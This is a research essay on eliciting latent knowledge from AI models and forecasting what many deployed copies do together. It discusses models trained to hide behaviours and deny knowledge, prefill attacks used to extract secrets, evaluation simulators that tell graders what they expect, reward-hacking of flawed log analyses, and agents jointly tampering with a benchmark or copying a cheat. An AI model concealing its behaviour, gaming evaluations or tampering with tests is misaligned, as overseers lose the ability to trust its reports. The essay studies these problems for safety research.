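In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tried to avoid defining knowledge. The aim is a question-answering system that is better informed than any simpler computation, under any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to that computation. Christiano calls such a system *ascription universal*.

We can attribute beliefs to a program in several ways. We can treat its answers as statements of what it believes. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it expects to happen. Or we can look at how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, it arguably knows that the number is prime.

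Christiano's main restriction is that the method of attributing beliefs must not do the difficult computation itself. This is a good reason not to say that a copy knows every outcome that could be computed from its policy. To get "the group will settle on 'African'" out of one GPT-4o copy, an interpreter has to collect 1,365 probabilities and simulate the group, which is most of the computation needed for the prediction.

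The system counts as better informed than a simpler computation if an observer who knows the system's beliefs would gain nothing from also seeing the beliefs attributed to that computation. For example, if the system forecasts that 25% of copies will give in, and the beliefs attributed to the simpler computation imply 30%, an observer who sees both should expect 25%.

No single system can be better informed than every possible computation, so Christiano lets the system's size depend on the size of the computation it is compared with, and hopes that it needs to be only slightly more powerful. For a copy advising one saver, the system would need to know only what that copy has worked out, which doesn't include the total.

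A system that competes with the whole deployment would have to know much more. Christiano suggests that ideas competing within a large enough group of people might produce something with its own beliefs, and he wants a universal system to be better informed than that too. A system competing with the deployment would therefore have to understand any convention the copies had settled on, but it would also need slightly more computing power than the entire deployment.

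Having all the data about an outcome wouldn't be enough to know it. Christiano imagines a computation that simulates two people in a room, atom by atom. A universal system would have to work out how the atoms relate to the people before it could answer questions about them. Similarly, a system with all 70,000 messages and files from the OpenAI incident would have to recognise that the agents were jointly tampering with a benchmark. Christiano describes his definition of universality as preliminary, and its least precise part is what counts as a "reasonable" way to attribute beliefs.

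### What the copies know between them

Sometimes no copy knows a fact that could be worked out from their pooled records. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this *distributed knowledge*. A group has it if someone who knew everything the members know would know the fact. Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois (2026), in *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge*, give a minimal example. Anne knows *p*, and Bill knows that *p* implies *q*. Neither knows *q*, but together they have distributed knowledge of it.

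Suppose three copies advise three different funds, and each recommends selling shares in the same small company. Each copy knows that buyers will take at most $100 million of the shares this week.

| Who pools their records | Recommended sales they know about |
|---|---|
| Copy 1 alone | $40 million |
| Copy 2 alone | $35 million |
| Copy 3 alone | $30 million |
| Copies 1 and 2 | $75 million |
| Copies 1 and 3 | $70 million |
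| Copies 2 and 3 | $65 million |
| All three | $105 million |

No copy knows that the recommended sales exceed what buyers will take, and no two copies could work it out together. All three could, so they have distributed knowledge of it. The calculation is a single sum, so the only obstacle is that the copies don't communicate. But in the naming game, one copy could have all the information and still need to do a long calculation.

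By pooling their records, identical copies learn which contexts the others have received and what they have done, but nothing new about their policy, because they all run the same one. The records cover only the past, so they don't determine how much next month's savers, who haven't yet written to any copy, will sell.

The definition of distributed knowledge also assumes logical omniscience, since the imaginary person who combines the records draws every conclusion that follows from them. In practice, someone has to work those conclusions out. Halpern and Moses call this *fact discovery* and give the example of deadlock, in which computer A may be waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. Each computer has a record only of which one it is waiting for, so a detection program has to combine the records to find the loop. A developer who adds up recommended sales from its logs is doing the same kind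 of work.

If the copies could all read and write one shared memory, each could see anything recorded there. With a shared record of recommended sales, all three copies would see the $105 million and might then change their advice.

A statement that a group has distributed knowledge of can become false when the members share what they know. For example, the three copies' records together imply that recommended sales have passed $100 million and that Copy 1 doesn't know this. That statement becomes false as soon as somebody tells Copy 1 about the sales. Balbiani and colleagues use a statement of the same form to show that agents can't always come to know what they have distributed knowledge of.

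### What "in principle" costs

A forecaster with all five inputs and enough computing power can simulate every copy. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *APS* that the number of calls to the model is the number of agents times the number of rounds. Ten million agents over eight rounds would need 80 million calls, which would cost $80,000 at a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per call. Real simulations can cost more per agent. Itkin (2026) writes in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that a single run with a thousand agents can cost up to tens of dollars and take up to tens of hours.

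Zheng and colleagues simulated ten million agents with about 210,000 calls, 381 times fewer. The agents had different survey-based profiles and chose among five responses to a fictional subway attack. In each round, the method queries the most unusual agents and a sample of typical ones, and assumes that agents similar to the typical ones respond as they do. It also queries some of the remaining agents to estimate the error this introduces, and corrects the total.

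The method saved a great deal of computing, but its forecast was only approximate. The final distribution of responses differed from the full simulation's by 0.094 on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. If the logarithms are to base 2, a forecast of 50% in a choice between two options would give a similar score when the true share is about 83%.

Itkin's method needs far fewer calls. It replaces each agent with a formula that has 2 to 12 adjustable numbers, fitted to between a few hundred and a few thousand of the model's decisions. A laptop can then simulate a group of any size.

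The accuracy of a formula for the average agent depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all *N* agents respond to the same figure, such as a published inflation rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so a group 100 times as large has a tenth of the error. If agents respond to their own neighbours or to private impressions, the formula can stay wrong no matter how many agents there are.

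For example, suppose a copy never recommends selling when its saver reports no fall in prices, recommends it 5% of the time after a reported fall of 10%, and recommends it 40% of the time after a reported fall of 20%. If half of the savers report no fall and half report a fall of 20%, the average reported fall is 10%, so the shortcut gives a prediction that 5% of copies will recommend selling. The true figure is 20%, and adding more copies doesn't reduce the error.

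Itkin calculates the group size at which the error stops shrinking as

*N** = *v*/*m*²

Here *m* is the average error from using the average report, and *v* is how much that error varies between agents. In a simulated economy, households' spending decisions followed a nearly straight line, and *N** was about 25,000. Their work decisions followed a sharp curve, and *N** was only 29. The error for work was already flat between 100 and 3,200 households. A forecaster can calculate *N** before running the simulation to find out how far to trust the shortcut.

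The table compares the methods' prices at the same invented rate of a tenth of a cent per call. The methods were built for different tasks, so the table shows only the rough scale of the savings.

| Method | Calls to the model | Price | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query every agent in every round | 80 million | $80,000 | The forecaster has all five inputs |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 210,000 | $210 | Similar agents respond alike |
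| Itkin | A few hundred to a few thousand | Less than $10 | A simple formula captures the response, and the average agent represents the group |
| Flint and colleagues' table for one pair of words | 1,365 | $1.37 | The game has few enough situations to list |

Computing the result of a naming game costs so little that it would be odd to deny that a model could know it, given the inputs and the tools to query itself. But it makes little sense to say that a model already knows an outcome that only the $80,000 simulation can reveal if nobody has run it.

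A model would also have to choose the right shortcut. Even if it has all 1,365 probabilities right, the equation for free mixing can predict the wrong word when each copy has only a few fixed contacts, as with GPT-4o's choice between "he" and "she".

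## What eliciting latent knowledge could recover

If a developer had a perfect reporter, which reports everything a copy knows and never makes anything up, its reports about a collective outcome would still be limited to what the copy already knew.

| What the copy has | Example | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the total | A model that forecasts share prices has learned to track how much stock people sell on its copies' advice | "About $25 billion this month, and I used that figure in my forecast" |
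| Its own tendencies, but no total | A copy knows how often it gives in to savers who argue with it | "I give in about 25% of the time, but I don't know how many savers are arguing" |
| The ability to compute a total from usage data | A copy can work out its advice for any saver, but doesn't know who is asking | "I have no figure, but I could calculate one from the savers' number, savings and attitudes to risk" |
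| Nothing that bears on the outcome | Copies with no preference between two file formats have all settled on one, and somebody asks a new copy which | "I don't know, and I have no reason to favour either" |

Elicitation recovers the total only from the price forecaster. In the file format case, questioning the new copy is useless, but looking at the other copies' files would give the answer.

Fewer copies may know their own tendencies than the table suggests. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that no single computation represents a rate across many situations. If they are right, a perfect reporter would often have to say that a copy doesn't know how often it gives in.

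### "I don't know" and "I know of no harm"

An honest "I don't know" is useful because the developer then knows to look elsewhere. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay $80,000 for a full simulation of a model's copies. A reassuring total that the model made up might persuade the developer to skip the simulation. If the model instead says "I don't know how many savers there are", the developer knows to get that number from its logs.

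If copies were planning a sell-off together, at least one of them would have to represent the plan, and a perfect reporter for that copy would reveal it. If perfect reporters for all the copies find no such plan, the remaining danger is harm that nobody intends, such as a sell-off that results from ten million cautious sales.

"I know of no harm" is easy to misread as "there is no harm". How much reassurance it gives depends on whether the copy would have known. Let *d* be the chance that the copy would know about the harm if it existed. If the reporter never raises false alarms, then

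odds of harm after the answer = odds before × (1 − *d*)

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) of a harmful sell-off, and a copy reports no harm. If the copy sees only one saver's conversation, its *d* is zero and the chance stays at 10%. If it can look up share prices and would notice the harm 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 7%. If it reads the developer's full records and would notice 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

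Asking all ten million copies doesn't help if *d* is zero for each of them. It helps only a little if they all look up the same share price, because they will mostly all notice the harm or all miss it. The developer should also ask how a copy would find out about the harm if there were any.

### Why feedback cannot guarantee honesty

In practice, a developer has to train the reporter, and the training may produce a dishonest one. Friedl and colleagues studied this problem mathematically. They call a fact *latent* for anyone who can't observe it directly, and point out that in ELK the word refers to what is hidden from the person asking, whether or not it is also hidden from the AI. For example, a drone may send its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. Neither the AI nor the operator directly observes the shapes of nearby objects, but the AI can infer them from laser data that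 the operator can't interpret.

A collective total can be hidden from the copy and visible to the developer, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

| Fact | Can the developer observe it? | Can a copy observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| What one saver asked, in a stored conversation | Yes | Yes, if it is the copy in that conversation |
| What an agent found in files that the developer hasn't seen | No | Yes, if it is that agent |
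| Last month's recommended sales on the developer's own service | Yes, by adding up its logs | No |
| Last month's recommended sales by copies that other people downloaded and run themselves | No | No |

Elicitation is most useful for the agent's files. To learn about sales on its own service, the developer should read its logs. Neither the developer nor any copy has the records for the downloaded copies, so even an excellent reporter could only guess.

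Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable. This standard is weak for rare harms. If a copy thinks there is a 10% chance of a sell-off, its honest answer to "Will there be a sell-off?" is no, and it would still be no at 49%. A developer that wants early warning therefore has to ask for the probability.

Their main result concerns training by feedback. Suppose that a developer trains a model to judge whether computer programs are correct, and scores its answers against an engineer's verdicts. The developer might get a model that says what it believes about each program. It might instead get an *evaluation simulator*, which predicts what the engineer would say. (The human simulator in the SmartVault example is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.)

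Like the SmartVault's two reporters, these models get the same score if the engineer judges every training program correctly. A method that uses only behaviour, and does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, may therefore produce either one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no such method is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. If the feedback contains mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

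The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and the favoured solutions might happen to be honest. Developers can also try to make training favour honest solutions. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that take longer to compute their answers, though they found ways this could fail. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that select agents by examining their internal activity.

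With totals, the developer can at least check a forecast against its logs a month later and reward the model for accuracy. But the reward then depends on how the logs are analyzed, so the model can learn to reproduce the analysis's mistakes. Suppose copies take a harmful action 20 times a month, and the analysis always misses ten of them because it discards small clusters of conversations. A forecast of ten will then get the best score, even though the correct number is 20.

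Friedl and colleagues assume that the developer and the agent describe the world with the same variables. They leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model of the world. A copy advising one saver may have nothing in its model that corresponds to the month's total. Their definition requires every answer to name a value, which rules out "I don't know," though that seems the natural answer.

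### What current methods recover

Researchers usually test elicitation on models that have information but deny or distort it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one model to write replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. They also trained models to keep two other types of secret. In all three settings, the most effective techniques used *prefill attacks*, in which a tester writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

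*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so the researchers didn't need to plant a secret. The models clearly had some of the information, because they occasionally answered correctly, though they often gave false answers.

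The researchers asked each of 90 questions ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from a small Qwen model by default and 73% after training it on examples of honesty. Those examples had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so they can't have taught the model the missing facts. For the same reason, honesty training alone wouldn't give a copy a total that it had never received or worked out.

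Some of the other successful methods seem to work by disrupting concealment instead of encouraging honesty. For example, the models told the truth more often when the prompt contained 16 unrelated questions and answers. No method removed every false answer. But when the researchers showed a model its own answers as if another model had written them, it detected the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

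A forecaster needs to know a model's tendencies as well as the facts it knows. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator with ten guesses at each model's behaviour succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and 58.0% using the best tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the model under investigation to continue.

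The gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents describing it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded with these models more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less with models that had learned their behaviour from examples of it, and hardly at all when those models had also received the tougher training against confessing. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can have a habit without having a description of it.

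Even a successful audit only identifies a behaviour, but a forecast requires knowing how often it occurs. The investigator also has to look in the right kind of situation. It identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, and in 41 when it could also read records of longer automated test conversations.

Another way to learn a model's tendencies is to train an *introspection adapter*, a small add-on meant to make the model describe its own behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained many versions of one model to have different known behaviours, trained a single adapter across them, and tested it on versions left out of that training. An adapter that works on new versions could give a forecaster a list of behaviours to measure.

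Some methods read a model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a model that answers plain-language questions about another model's internal activity. Researchers used it to recover a secret word that the other model would hint at but never say. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated internal activity into readable text. AI investigators given these translations beat the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

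In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that used the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted the model. One tool that pushed this activity towards honesty reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for situations where people can't supply correct answers. Some of these methods use no human labels, and others train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will generalise to hard ones. None performed reliably under the three conditions tested, each of which has a parallel in collective outcomes.

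In one condition, the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. This distraction lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, apparently because they detected agreement instead of truth. A reporter asked about the savers could likewise detect whether the advice sounds prudent.

Most methods for eliciting latent knowledge also did poorly when their training set had almost no bad examples. In one test, they had to rank malicious computer commands as more suspicious than harmless ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, nearly every method ranked a random pair of one malicious and one harmless command correctly at most 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The exception learned from a separate set of easy questions and reached 87% with the larger of the two models tested. Collective harm may be even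 harder to learn from examples, because every conversation that contributes to it can look harmless.

In the last condition, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, which a good method should score as neither true nor false. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths solutions. A reporter with this flaw might give a confident figure for the savers' total when it should indicate uncertainty. The parallel is inexact because, unlike the opinions, the total has a true value, although the copy can't access it.

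These experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and left out methods that retrain the whole model. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people use elicitation methods when they have no answers to check against. Failures in predicting totals are easier to notice, since a developer can often check the totals later.

### A combined procedure

Elicitation is more useful to a developer as one step in a longer procedure.

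| Step | In the savers' case | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit or measure responses | Ask copies how they treat nervous savers, then give fresh copies such savers' messages | The model misdescribes or hides its own behaviour |
| Supply usage data | Take the number of savers, their savings and their attitudes to risk from logs | The forecaster knows the policy but not who is asking |
| Simulate the group | Let sales lower prices, and let lower prices change what later savers ask | Small effects build on one another or pass a threshold |
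| Test groups of real copies | Run copies in an artificial market and read what they write | Copies create situations that the simulation left out |
| Compare with pooled deployment records | Check each day's forecast against the sales that the copies recommended | Usage changes, or an earlier step was wrong |

In the savers' case, recommended stock holdings fell by $27 billion to $39 billion, based on measured responses and usage data. If every dollar sold prompts another 50 cents of sales, total selling in the simulation is twice that, or $54 billion to $78 billion. A developer that stopped after the usage data would then miss half of the selling.

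Suppose the forecast for the first day is $2 billion and the records show $3 billion. The developer can look for the error by replacing its assumptions with recorded values one at a time. If using the savers' actual attitudes to risk raises the forecast to $3 billion, the usage data were probably wrong. If that makes no difference, the developer can give the day's messages to fresh copies to see whether it measured the responses badly. In the meantime, the developer should keep the forecast away from the deployed copies so that it doesn't change what they do.

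Researchers have tried parts of this procedure. Williams and colleagues measured responses to real messages and compared their forecasts with deployment, but they studied copies that don't interact. Flint and colleagues measured responses, simulated groups and checked some of the results with live models, but only in a small game. If anybody can download a model's weights, the developer would lack most of the usage data and deployment records.

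In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show why tests should include large groups. They asked three models to write strategies for games in which selfish choices hurt the group, and then to turn the strategies into computer programs. In some prompts they asked for a selfish strategy, and in others for one that served everybody. They then ran groups of 4 to 256 programs, all written by the same model.

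In one game, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which shrinks if they take too much. Scores range from 0% for the worst possible total reward to 100% for the best. Groups of four programs written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well with any mix of selfish and public-spirited strategies, and by that test Gemini was the safest of the three models. In groups of 64, its programs scored only 50% even when all of them were meant to serve the group. The public-spirited programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size.

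Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and type of strategy used by higher earners. In the long run, groups of four scored 65%, 57% and 91% in the three games, while groups of 64 scored 4%, 23% and 15%. The rules explain part of the drop. In the game that fell from 65% to 4%, each dollar a player contributes is doubled and split equally, so the contributor gets back 50 cents in a group of four but about 3 cents in a group of 64. The scores also depended on how strongly users imitated success, but larger groups remained riskier when the researchers varied this.

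The imitation experiment shows that users may respond to good or bad results by giving their agents different instructions, which changes the context distribution. Tests with fixed instructions can miss this problem.

Because these groups consisted of programs, people could read each strategy before using it, and running large groups required no further calls to the models. But the programs couldn't talk to each other or react to anything outside the game. Only groups of live copies could show agents copying a teammate's accepted cheat, as Vaid's agents did, or neglecting to check the whole program, as Srinivasan and colleagues' did.

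### Whether a missing total is a failure of ELK

A copy with no estimate of what the copies collectively do can honestly say so, and in one sense that clearly isn't a failure of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model unambiguously knows that a different answer is better. They also call ELK much narrower than the whole problem of aligning AI.

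"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also requires the model with a reporter to run in about the same time as the original model, and its training to take a similar amount of computation. A reporter that simulated ten million copies before answering would break that requirement. The paper doesn't present elicitation as a way to make up for ignorance elsewhere, and it acknowledges that an AI unaware of an adversary can't protect people from that adversary.

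"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also says there is a good chance that honest answers to plain questions, such as whether people are safe, would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. But if overseers check the copies' advice to savers one piece at a time, as people check plans in the SmartVault, they will approve all ten million sales, even if the reporter answers every question honestly. Oversight that relies only on such answers therefore doesn't cover harm that the sales cause together.

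The overseers could instead treat the decision to give this model to ten million savers for a month as a single action, and ask about its results. A model that predicts those results well would have to account for what the copies do together, so it would need the usage data and a way to calculate or simulate the total. It might then foresee a sell-off that its developer hasn't noticed. If it didn't report this, the developer would need a solution to ELK to find out.
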